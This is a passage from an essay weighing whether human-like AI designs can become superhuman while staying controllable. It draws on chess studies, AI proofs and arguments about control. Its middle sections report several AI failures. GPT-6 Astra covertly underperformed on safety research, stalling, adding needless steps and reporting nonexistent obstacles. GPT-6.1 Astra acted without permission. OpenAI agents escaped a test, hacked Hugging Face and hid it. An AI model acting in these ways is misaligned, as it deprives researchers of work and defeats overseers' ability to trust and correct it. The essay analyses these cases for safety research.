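The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated one in more than random errors. This result fits with Maia, a program that imitates good amateurs and plays worse than they do. It is also a reason to expect little from voting among the very best experts, who are more likely to share whatever errors remain. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts couldn't.

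Later work found other ways for a model to outperform the experts it imitates. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew only part of it, and trained models on what the experts wrote. When 100 experts each had 20% of the facts right but made different mistakes, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

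Voting doesn't work if people who know little about a subject share the same misconceptions, but a model can still learn to follow the specialists as long as people write more about what they know. In Abreu and colleagues' tests, a model trained on data from enough specialists became nearly perfect even when each one knew only 1% of the facts. Real language models get much of their breadth this way. That breadth already makes them unlike any individual, but it doesn't make them better than the best specialist in each subject, which superhuman general intelligence requires.

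Each question in the hardest test required one fact from each of two experts, so no single expert could answer it. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate fact before answering. Combining knowledge in this way could let a model outperform every specialist, but making a discovery takes much more than joining two known facts. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery".

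A more impressive combination came in 2026, when an OpenAI reasoning model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. The problem is to arrange points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, the model used tools that had been standard in number theory for decades but seemed far-fetched for this problem.

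The mathematician Thomas Bloom wrote that to find the proof, a person would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, work on the assumption that Erdős was wrong, think of translating the problem into number theory, and know a fairly specialised branch of number theory. Few people meet all four conditions, but none is beyond human ability. Nine mathematicians checked the proof and shortened it. Imitation alone probably didn't produce this result, because reasoning models also learn by reinforcement learning. Steven Byrnes expects reinforcement learning to wear away the human-likeness that comes from imitation.

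### The best case for a ceiling

The strong objection is most plausible if superhuman performance requires something that human-like thinking rules out. One candidate is a thought with more parts than human working memory can hold, which is only a handful at a time. For example, a plan might depend on 200 considerations, any two of which could affect each other, making 19,900 pairs. A person could list all the pairs but would struggle to work out their combined effect.

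With enough paper and time, a person can carry out any calculation that a computer can, one small step at a time. A system that works in human-sized steps could do the same much faster, so limited working memory doesn't prove that H(r) stays below S if r can grow without limit.

But this reply makes human-likeness too easy to achieve. Someone who worked through a chess engine's program by hand would eventually produce superhuman moves without understanding any of them. A person could take every step, but the reasoning as a whole would not resemble a person's. A stricter rule would require people to be able to see why the whole plan makes sense. That rule might well limit the system's capability, because some good plans may have no explanation short enough for anyone to grasp. Whether the strong objection is true therefore depends partly on how much human-likeness the design requires.

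The other candidate is a concept that people lack. If the best way to design a drug or run an economy depends on ideas that no person has, a system limited to human concepts will not find it. But people acquire new concepts. Nobody had the concept of natural selection 300 years ago, and now schoolchildren learn it. The strong objection holds only if there are concepts that people cannot learn and a system needs them to beat the best experts at nearly everything.

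### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess offers a way to look for concepts that humans don't use, because the superhuman program AlphaZero taught itself to play. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaZero's internal representations of its own games with those of human games. In one late layer of the network, the representations of its own games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those of human games in 7,857, though the positions in its games were no more varied than the human ones. This hints that AlphaZero has some concepts that don't appear in human play.

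The researchers then searched for individual concepts, representing each as a direction in the network's internal numbers that accompanies a particular plan. They kept the concepts that another AI could learn and use, and discarded those that human games could account for just as well.

Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's answers and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

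| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, but each attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so the fourth grandmaster's gain amounts to one extra puzzle. The later puzzles may also have been easier, and the study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers. The grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, so their scores may understate what they had learned.

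The grandmasters' comments suggest that the ideas were unusual but intelligible. In one puzzle, AlphaZero advances a bishop and retreats it a move later, which provokes a pawn move that weakens the position around Black's king. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to its final square, but called AlphaZero's move clever after seeing the analysis. Provoking a weakness is an old trick, but using it to make a queen sacrifice work several moves later was new. Schut and colleagues suspect that people have fixed expectations about which ideas suit which positions, while AlphaZero learned without them.

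This is good evidence that humans can learn some concepts from beyond human play. It can't show that they could learn all of them, because the researchers selected only concepts that were simple to represent and that another AI could learn. The grandmasters also didn't discover the concepts themselves. A human-like system would need some way to make such discoveries, and AlphaZero made them through the kind of unrestricted self-play that a human-like design might have to give up.

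### The AI proofs of 2026

Mathematics now provides stronger examples of AI going beyond the best human experts. One is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) explains it as a problem about colouring the points of a network. Whenever you colour a point, rules dictate the colour of every point connected to it. The rules can conflict, so the aim is to satisfy as many as possible. Roughly, the conjecture is that even when some colouring satisfies nearly all the rules, no efficient method can always find one that satisfies more than a tiny fraction.

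By 2018, mathematicians had got about halfway to a proof. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a complete proof produced by AI, along with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new. Inventing a new construction seems more like discovery than like taking a vote among human experts.

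*Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used an internal version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, specialists had confirmed that the code proves the right statement and that every step is valid.

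*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes Alpöge's account of the collaboration. Alpöge chose the approach, which was to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied crucial steps, including the length of a chain of "theta lifts", an existing tool that in this proof takes the place of something whole numbers lack. Alpöge calls the result a descendant of an argument that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem.

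These systems began by learning from human writing, but nobody designed them to reason as people do, so their proofs are better evidence about C(r), the best that any design can do, than about H(r). The proofs do show that a system which starts from human text can outdo the best human experts at some things. The Riemann proof also suggests that human concepts, arranged in the right way, can take a system well beyond what people have managed. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. From Alpöge's description, the proof may have needed mostly a new connection.

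Understanding AI raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Proofs are unusual because a computer can check them instantly, so a model can try thousands of flawed arguments and keep the one that works. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. No person has produced one either, so this doesn't show that AI is behind people.

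People can't yet follow the whole Riemann proof. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Reading 17 million lines would take about 16 years at ten seconds a line and eight hours a day.

That may be temporary. Defector reports that others have since compressed the code to 300,000 lines, or 76,000 with extreme effort, and that leading mathematicians are starting to understand it. Reading 76,000 lines at the same pace would take less than a month, though heavily compressed code is slower to read. Mathematicians also found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* quotes Jonathan Keating of Oxford, who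 said the proof used things that people had "toyed with" but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. The full Riemann proof looked completely different to him at first glance.

There is still no clear case of a result that people cannot understand even with time and help. But AI now finds some results much faster than people can understand them. Being able to understand a result eventually is little help to someone who has to supervise the system while it works.

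### Whether the result is still human-like

The survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014) named human-like architectures as one of the two most promising long-term approaches to safe general AI. The evidence since then gives no good reason to think that every such design must stay below the superhuman level. But the approach works only if a system can become superhuman without losing the resemblance to humans that helps people control it.

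Running a human-like system faster or in more copies keeps it human-like but, as with Conjecture's macros, can produce more work than people can check. At 50 times human speed, each copy does a 40-hour week of thinking in 48 minutes, so it would finish more than a week's work during a supervisor's one-hour lunch break.

Improving how a human-like system thinks also makes it less human-like. Sotala points out that people automatically use their own minds as a model for others, and that fairly small differences are enough to mislead them. People who feel calm, for example, overestimate how much self-control they will have when they are upset. A system that thinks like a person except for a few removed biases and one extra sense could be more misleading than an obviously alien one, because its supervisors would keep trusting their intuitions about it. If the system could also modify itself,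 those intuitions might go out of date faster than people could correct them.

A system should stay legible longer than it stays familiar, because engineers can still read its steps after its ideas have become strange. But they may not understand what they read. The Riemann proof was legible from the first day, and even its co-author couldn't explain it.

A developer could try to keep a system familiar by letting it use a new concept only after people had learned the concept well enough to predict what the system would do with it. The system's thinking could then improve only as fast as its supervisors could learn. In Schut and colleagues' study, the people in the supervisors' position were some of the world's best chess players, and they still got just over half of the new puzzles wrong after studying AlphaZero's answers.

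## Weighing control against capability

Even if a human-like design could eventually become superhuman, a developer who chose it would probably have a less capable system than rivals with the same resources. One reply to this weak objection is that the missing capability doesn't matter, because capability counts only when operators can reliably direct, correct and stop the system. On this view, an unrestricted system could beat a human-like one on every test and still be the worse choice.

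The reply combines the claim that capability is useless if nobody can direct it with the claim that it may do harm. A developer who pays for useless capability wastes money, but if that capability is also dangerous, other people may suffer for the developer's choice.

### Whether capability is useful when nobody can direct it

In *Covert Underperformance on Safety Research Tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without telling anyone. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company first noticed the problem in August, when its researchers complained that Astra kept stalling. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, dropped working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project, on how to test models for sabotage, made no progress for days, then advanced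 quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

OpenAI investigated with pairs of coding tasks that used technically identical code. It changed the names, comments and documents so that one task looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. A hidden marking scheme listed the items a good solution should include. Astra completed about 10% of the items when the work looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, according to the extracts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi.

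Open refusals explain little of the difference. OpenAI removed several kinds of run from the comparison, one after another, and the gap barely moved until the last step:

| Runs removed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Explicit refusals | 5 points |
| Also runs where Astra wrote that it would secretly withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also runs where Astra wrote of even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

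Ethical doubt therefore seems to be involved, even when Astra never wrote down a decision to hold back. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research. It considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, though it can't rule out motives that Astra didn't write down. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. One of the automated graders in that training gave slightly higher scores to secret underperformance than to either refusing or doing the whole job, but OpenAI couldn't establish that this was the cause.

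Safety researchers therefore got no benefit from some of Astra's ability. A model that completed 12% of the items under either description would be less capable than Astra but more useful to them. Secretly poor work can also be worse than no work, because a researcher may conclude that a good idea has failed. Astra did not always hold back, though. In employees' everyday use, it wrote that it had decided to secretly withhold help in only 0.25% of safety requests, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests. These figures are probably too low, because in the experiment Astra usually held back without writing that it would.

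None of this is evidence that a human-like design would do better, since people also put less effort into work they disapprove of and often don't admit it. Legibility might help more. In one case, Astra was working on an experiment that trained a model to evade monitoring. It left out a code repair because the repair might have helped the experiment, and it didn't mention the omission. Cognitive Emulation would require a system to record the search for a repair and the decision to use it as separate steps, so a reader could see where the work had stopped.

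OpenAI has also given up capability that it couldn't direct well enough. It cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The model was better than its predecessor at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits and explaining what it had done. It would carry on without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this was unsafe. It was also less likely to stop before finishing a task, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to encourage this persistence while keeping a model within bounds.

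By late November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by thezvi, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. Most of the feedback was negative, but the model was very useful to people who could set up their work so that this weakness didn't matter.

Capability can be useful even when nobody can direct it, depending largely on how easily people can check the result. Mathematicians couldn't follow everything Claude did to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but a computer could check the proof. No such check exists for a recommendation on how to reorganise a hospital, so the hospital's managers need to trust the reasoning behind it.

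The tasks on which human-like designs lose the most capability, such as playing Go, are often the easiest to check. This helps the case for human-like designs, because a developer could use unrestricted systems for those tasks and keep human-like ones for work that is harder to judge. But checking the result won't reveal what else a system did to get it.

### When the risk of harm justifies the loss

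In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a secure test, hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, and tried to hide what they were doing, as Bensinger reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (2026). OpenAI separately paused internal access to a model trained for very long tasks because it had failed in ways the company's tests hadn't caught. OpenAI explains in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that persistence helps such models solve open-ended problems but also gives them more chances to do something unwanted. The company restored limited access after adding new tests and closer monitoring.

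Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI designed its agents. A rule for choosing between designs should therefore count losses to everyone and not just to the developer. Let V be the value of the unrestricted design and h the share of that value that the human-like design keeps. Let L be the loss in a catastrophe, and let q and q′ be the probabilities of a catastrophe with the unrestricted and the human-like design. The human-like design is the better choice when

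(q − q′)L > (1 − h)V.

The left side is the expected loss that the human-like design avoids, and the right side is the value it gives up. Suppose V is 100, h is 0.7, L is 1,000 and q is 5%. The answer then depends on q′:

| | q′ = 1% | q′ = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss avoided | 40 | 20 |
| Value given up | 30 | 30 |
| Better choice | Human-like | Unrestricted |

These numbers are only illustrative. The break-even point is q′ = 2%, and no existing test could distinguish a design with a 1% risk of catastrophe from one with a 3% risk.

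Estimates of q also vary widely. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, has said there is a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls this timescale an outlier even among people who worry about extreme risks, most of whom think such risks are a few years away. Donald Trump has called such concerns a hoax, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*.

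The rule is also very sensitive to L. If L were a million, the human-like design would be worth choosing even if it reduced the risk by only 0.003 percentage points. But if q′ were 1%, the human-like design would have an expected loss of 10,000 and a value of only 70, so building neither system would be far better. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be that bad needs to compare both designs with not building at all.

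Two adjustments make the comparison fairer. The first is to count only value that people can use. If operators can't direct a fifth of what the unrestricted system can do, its value falls from 100 to 80. Choosing a human-like system worth 70, all of it usable, then loses only 10, and even a q′ of 3% is low enough to justify that choice. The claim that undirected capability is useless therefore reduces the value lost by choosing control.

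The other adjustment is to compare designs with their ordinary safeguards in place. OpenAI already monitors its agents and, Bensinger reports, has told two members of Congress that it is developing automated shutdown. If safeguards like these cut each design's risk by 40%, q falls from 5% to 3%, q′ from 1% to 0.6%, and the expected loss avoided from 40 to 24, which no longer justifies giving up 30. Better safeguards for every system can therefore weaken the case for a special architecture. The case strengthens again if safeguards fail to keep up. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki warned at Astra's launch that progress in intelligence doesn't guarantee progress in alignment.

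### Converting a capability gap into a delay

For a developer with competitors, a capability gap matters mainly because of how long it takes to close. That time is easy to estimate using the "time horizon", a measure of capability from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model should complete half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

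If one design's time horizon is g times as long as another's, the second design is behind by

3.6 months × log₂ g.

A fourfold gap is two doublings, or about seven months. The table also gives the delay if progress were half as fast:

| Gap in time horizon | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7.2 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.1 months | 4.2 months |
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |
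| 4 times | 7.2 months | 14.4 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 24 months |

The conversion assumes that the human-like design improves as fast as its rivals and doesn't plateau before reaching their current level. If its time horizon doubled every five months instead of every 3.6, it would take ten months, not seven, to reach that level from a fourfold gap. The lag would also grow, to nearly 15 months for the level its rivals attain a year from now.

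It also assumes a constant pace of progress, which is doubtful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Faster progress shortens the delay in months, but more can happen in each month.

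The least safe assumption may be that time horizons reflect useful capability. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do inside AI companies. He finds that on real work, models succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

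OpenAI's own figures support this. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. By contrast, the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks. Part of this discrepancy arises because METR times experts who are new to a project, and they work more slowly than staff who know it well. But Naam also finds that AI's performance on real tasks at OpenAI improved much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends had suggested. If so, a fourfold gap in practical ability could take well over seven months to close.

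How much a delay matters depends on the customer. A tax office that replaces its software every ten years would hardly notice a seven-month delay, but a company that hopes to automate AI research before its competitors might consider it decisive.

### Whether careful developers would lose to careless ones

The competition objection is that a company building Cognitive Emulation would lose to less careful rivals. While it checked every component, its rivals would scale up whatever worked and attract the customers and investment. Hardly anyone would use the safe design, and the rivals' systems would create most of the risk.

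The gap could also widen by itself. METR thinks help from AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up at Anthropic. If so, the company with the best AI can improve it fastest. Outsiders can't easily verify METR's view, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. But a company with the most capable product can usually raise more money too, so a lead tends to grow under either explanation.

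Conjecture's founders can reply that their roadmap assumes a society that has decided not to race to superintelligence. This reply is consistent, but it largely concedes the objection that the design can't protect people unless something else restrains the rivals.

A more commercial reply is that customers want systems they can control. OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra supports this, as do the complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra. But customers mostly care about harm to themselves. If an agent finishes its task by breaking into a stranger's server, its user may never find out. Poor controllability also doesn't always keep a product off the market. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while acknowledging that it was more likely than earlier models to conceal its reasoning.

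Leading companies sometimes slow down voluntarily. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's added caution to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. These delays have been short compared with the one a human-like design might cause. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by six weeks, which corresponds to a capability gap of only about 1.3 times by METR's doubling time.

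The break-even rule can be extended to include a rival. Suppose that if a careful developer chooses the human-like design, there is a probability s that a rival takes its place with an unrestricted system of equal value V and a catastrophe risk of q″. For society as a whole, the human-like design is then the better choice when

(1 − s)[(q − q′)L − (1 − h)V] > s(q″ − q)L.

If the rival's system is exactly as risky as the one the careful developer would otherwise have built, the right side is zero and competition doesn't change which design is better. When the rival takes over, society gets the unrestricted system anyway, with the same value and risk. The careful developer loses its business, but its restraint harms nobody else.

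The answer changes if the rival is more reckless. In the earlier example with q′ at 1%, the human-like design has a net advantage of 10. If q″ is 8%, a 25% chance of losing to the rival cancels that advantage. "Someone worse will build it" is therefore a serious argument, but only for a developer with good reason to think its own unrestricted system would be safer than the rival's. Companies are poor judges of this, and if each believes the others are more reckless, none will restrain itself.

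### Microsoft's decision to put control first

Microsoft has said it will accept less capability for the sake of control. It calls its aim "Humanist Superintelligence", meaning advanced AI designed around human needs, direction and control. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. Microsoft says the code's one overriding objective is that people must keep meaningful control over AI.

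The code takes precedence over the policies of the business running a model, which take precedence over the user's instructions. Neither the business nor the user can switch off the requirements for human control, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). Models must accept attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and stay within the scope people have authorised. Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* adds that models must not hide their reasoning from reviewers and should fail a task rather than break a rule to finish it.

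That last requirement means accepting less capability on individual tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra, which continued without permission, might complete more tasks than a model that obeyed the requirement. The ban on hidden reasoning matters just as much, because a model with ethical doubts could otherwise comply by failing at the task without saying so, as GPT-6 Astra did.

Microsoft's approach doesn't depend on a human-like architecture, and in one respect it aims to make models less human-like. The code forbids models to imitate consciousness or claim feelings, because Microsoft believes that training them to do so "increases the challenge of containment, control, and alignment". Conjecture also wanted to leave out most emotions, but Microsoft hopes to get control from rules and training, which would probably reduce capability less than a new architecture would. If this works, a human-like design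 would be worth the extra loss of capability only if it reduced the risk well below what Microsoft achieves.

Nobody knows yet whether Microsoft's code will work. When Microsoft published the draft, it had not trained any model on the code, and it plans to use a revised version from 2027. It also asked the public how to make terms such as "human flourishing" concrete enough to evaluate, and how the rules should apply when many AI agents work together. A rule about staying within scope is easier to write than to make a model follow. OpenAI also wanted GPT-6.1 Astra to stay within scope, but couldn't make it do so reliably enough to release it.

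## Judging whether people alone could align a superhuman system

A rule that people must keep control of an AI, like Microsoft's, is only useful if they can tell whether the AI is following it. That would be hardest if superhuman general intelligence turned out to need a non-human design. Developers would then have to align a system that was more capable than they were and didn't think as they do. People who say they couldn't do this may be making any of three claims, which run from strongest to weakest:

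- Impossible in principle: no method could align such a system, whoever or whatever applied it.
- Impossible without AI help: a method may exist, but people couldn't find it or apply it on their own.
- Unsolved so far: nobody has a method that works.

Years of failed attempts at alignment show only that the problem is unsolved, and don't prove that people can't solve it. Eliezer Yudkowsky has said that when he calls something in this field impossible, he means "I can't see any way to do that", and that he has no mathematical proof of impossibility.

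### Yampolskiy's case that control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes the most thorough case for the strongest claim. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, had co-written the 2014 survey that named human-like architectures as a promising route to safe AI. In the 2020 paper, he considers the hardest version of the problem, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and argues that people can't be completely certain of having both safety and control.

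He distinguishes four types of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would do them good. The more the car relies on its own judgement, the fewer foolish orders it carries out and the less control the passenger has.

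Yampolskiy uses a paradox to argue against explicit control. If someone orders an AI to "Disobey!", it can't obey without disobeying, so no AI can follow every possible order. This is true, but it's a fairly weak objection to control. Passengers control a lift even though it can't go up and down at the same time, and an order to stop, which matters most for control, contains no paradox.

He also offers a proof that superintelligence is unpredictable. Anyone who could predict all its decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. But control rarely requires predicting every decision. A beginner can't predict a chess engine's next move, but can be sure it will be legal if the software rejects illegal ones. The proof is more worrying for an AI that acts in the wider world, where nobody can list the permitted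 actions in advance.

Another argument comes from Rice's theorem, which implies that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is safe. The usual reply is that developers don't have to certify every program, because they can build one that they know how to certify. Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but doubts that it will happen. A leading machine learning conference might attract 10,000 people, of whom 100 go to the safety workshop. Even if those 100 were ten times as productive as everyone else, he reasons, they would have only about a 9% chance of building the first general AI.

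A few companies lead the field and all of them employ safety researchers, so conference attendance is a poor guide to who will build a superhuman system. However, nobody fully understands how a trained model works, so certifying one can be nearly as hard as certifying an arbitrary program, even if everyone who trained it cared about safety. This supports designs made from parts people understand, such as Cognitive Emulation, but not human-like designs in general. Stuart Russell, whom Yampolskiy quotes, lists whole brain emulation among the methods guaranteed to produce a system nobody understands.

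Another argument relies on the law of requisite variety from cybernetics, under which a controller needs enough different responses to counter whatever might disturb the thing it controls. Yampolskiy concludes that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model everything it might do. But the variety they need depends on what they are trying to achieve. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without modelling the movement of the air. Cutting the power to a data centre would likewise defeat many plans, unless the AI had already copied itself elsewhere or persuaded someone to leave the power on. Because an AI, unlike a room, could resist control in these ways, the argument identifies a real difficulty, but it doesn't show that control is impossible.

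Finally, Yampolskiy argues that a controller must be at least as intelligent as the system it controls. People would then need a controlled superintelligence before they could build one. The argument comes close to assuming its conclusion. He gives the example of babies, who get far more intelligent adults to look after them, and points out that the babies are not in control. That is a good reason to distinguish alignment from control, but it also means that a less intelligent party can sometimes get alignment without control.

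Most of these arguments rule out only complete certainty. Yampolskiy thinks certainty is necessary when humanity's existence is at stake. No technology meets that standard, and people regularly accept small risks of very large disasters. Tamlyn Hunt's opinion piece in Scientific American, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, includes a reply from Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, that there is no "perfect" in the real world, only "good enough" and "not good enough". Yampolskiy told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of success from 1% to 2%. That estimate is very pessimistic, but someone who had proved the problem unsolvable would put the chance at zero.

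### What the ants could not ask for

Suppose an AI were willing to do whatever people wanted. They might still be unable to tell it what that was, according to Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*. If an AI is as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, many of its options will involve ideas that no person has. Nobody can give an example of such an option, so Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants, and writes seven short memoirs in which the humans follow different rules:

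| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tasks the ants understand, such as building bridges | A disease kills the ants, and the humans never learn enough to help |
| Whatever brings them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them next to the colonies |
| Study freely, but help only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus and don't treat it |
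| Study freely and give advice | They can tell the ants where food is, but can't explain infection |
| Act on what they learn, in ways the ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away, but can't use an antifungal |
| Anything that leaves the ant hill as it is | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect ants that can never leave Earth |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood | A divided council decides to send some ants travelling at nearly the speed of light |

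Rules that limit the humans to what ants can understand also rule out the antifungal. Without that limit, the humans end up deciding for themselves what is good for ants. It may not even make sense to ask what an ant would want if it understood physics, because such an ant would be a very different creature.

The stories are most persuasive when the gap in ability is enormous. Superhuman general intelligence requires a much smaller one, and people can learn from a system that is moderately ahead of them, as chess grandmasters did from AlphaZero. Conitzer acknowledges that AI may never get much further ahead than that, but sees no good reason to count on it. He cites quantum physics as evidence that human understanding has limits, since people still struggle to grasp it intuitively after a century. But engineers use it to design computer chips, so people can direct the use of a theory without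 grasping it intuitively.

The ants would also be better off if they could reliably stop the humans. They would still miss out on the antifungal, but if more of them were being eaten, they could end the arrangement without knowing what an anteater farm was. Conitzer grants that some of these outcomes might be good enough. People who settled for control would have to accept giving up benefits they couldn't imagine.

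### Whether governing requires comparable minds

People would also have to check that a superhuman system was doing what they had asked. We already have institutions for checking on powerful experts, but Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that these depend on the experts and the people checking them having comparable minds. Rost considers an AI with limited legal authority over people, for example to verify that countries comply with a treaty, and assumes that it is at least trying to do its job.

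Legislators can oversee a central bank even though most of them couldn't set interest rates well. They can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor and appoint someone else. If one of these checks is weak, the others can compensate, so legislators can still replace the head of a secretive bank. Rost argues that with an AI far more capable than its overseers, the checks all fail together, because each requires people to be able to evaluate the AI's work.

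Rost finds that the AI would fail four of six requirements for acceptable authority in ways that better technology wouldn't fix. Clever institutions might solve two of these problems: the tendency of the AI's powers to expand and the danger of relying on a single system. The other two, which would need new political theory, are that people couldn't judge the reasons the AI gave for its decisions and couldn't effectively contest its power to interfere in their lives.

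The argument requires reasoning that people can't follow even with full access to it. Secrecy alone is a lesser problem. Wisconsin's supreme court ruled in 2016 that judges could consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, although its developer kept its workings secret. Experts could have understood those workings if the company had disclosed them. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an intermediate case, since people had full access to it from the start but are only gradually coming to understand it.

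Rost takes the requirements from democratic theory, which assumes that citizens can understand their rulers, so one could object that an AI nobody can understand is bound to fail those requirements. Rost replies that the same requirements give mixed results for courts, central banks and other existing institutions. This shows that they are useful for judging human institutions, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the AI in the example exceeds human understanding by definition. The point about checks failing together still holds. A company that relies on audits, explanations and penalties may think it has three safeguards when all of them depend on the same people understanding the same system.

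### How well weaker overseers do in experiments

Researchers can't yet test people against a system that is superhuman at nearly everything, so they often use a weak AI model in the people's place. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the best-known design in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a weak model on correct answers and had it answer new questions, making some mistakes. They then trained a stronger model on the weak model's answers, and compared it with an identical strong model trained on correct ones. Their measure was the share of the gap that the weakly taught model recovered:

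(weakly taught model's score − weak model's score) ÷ (correctly taught model's score − weak model's score).

Suppose a weak model scores 60, a strong model trained on correct labels scores 80, and the same strong model trained on the weak model's labels scores 72. Training on the weak labels has then recovered 12 of the 20 points between the weak model and the correctly trained one, or 60% of the gap. When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model about as good as GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. It recovered much less when trained to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to what alignment requires.

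A student model can outperform its teacher in this way because it already has a lot of knowledge, and the teacher's answers mainly show it what kind of answer to give. Both models are now very old. The experiment is encouraging mostly for an AI that isn't working against its overseer.

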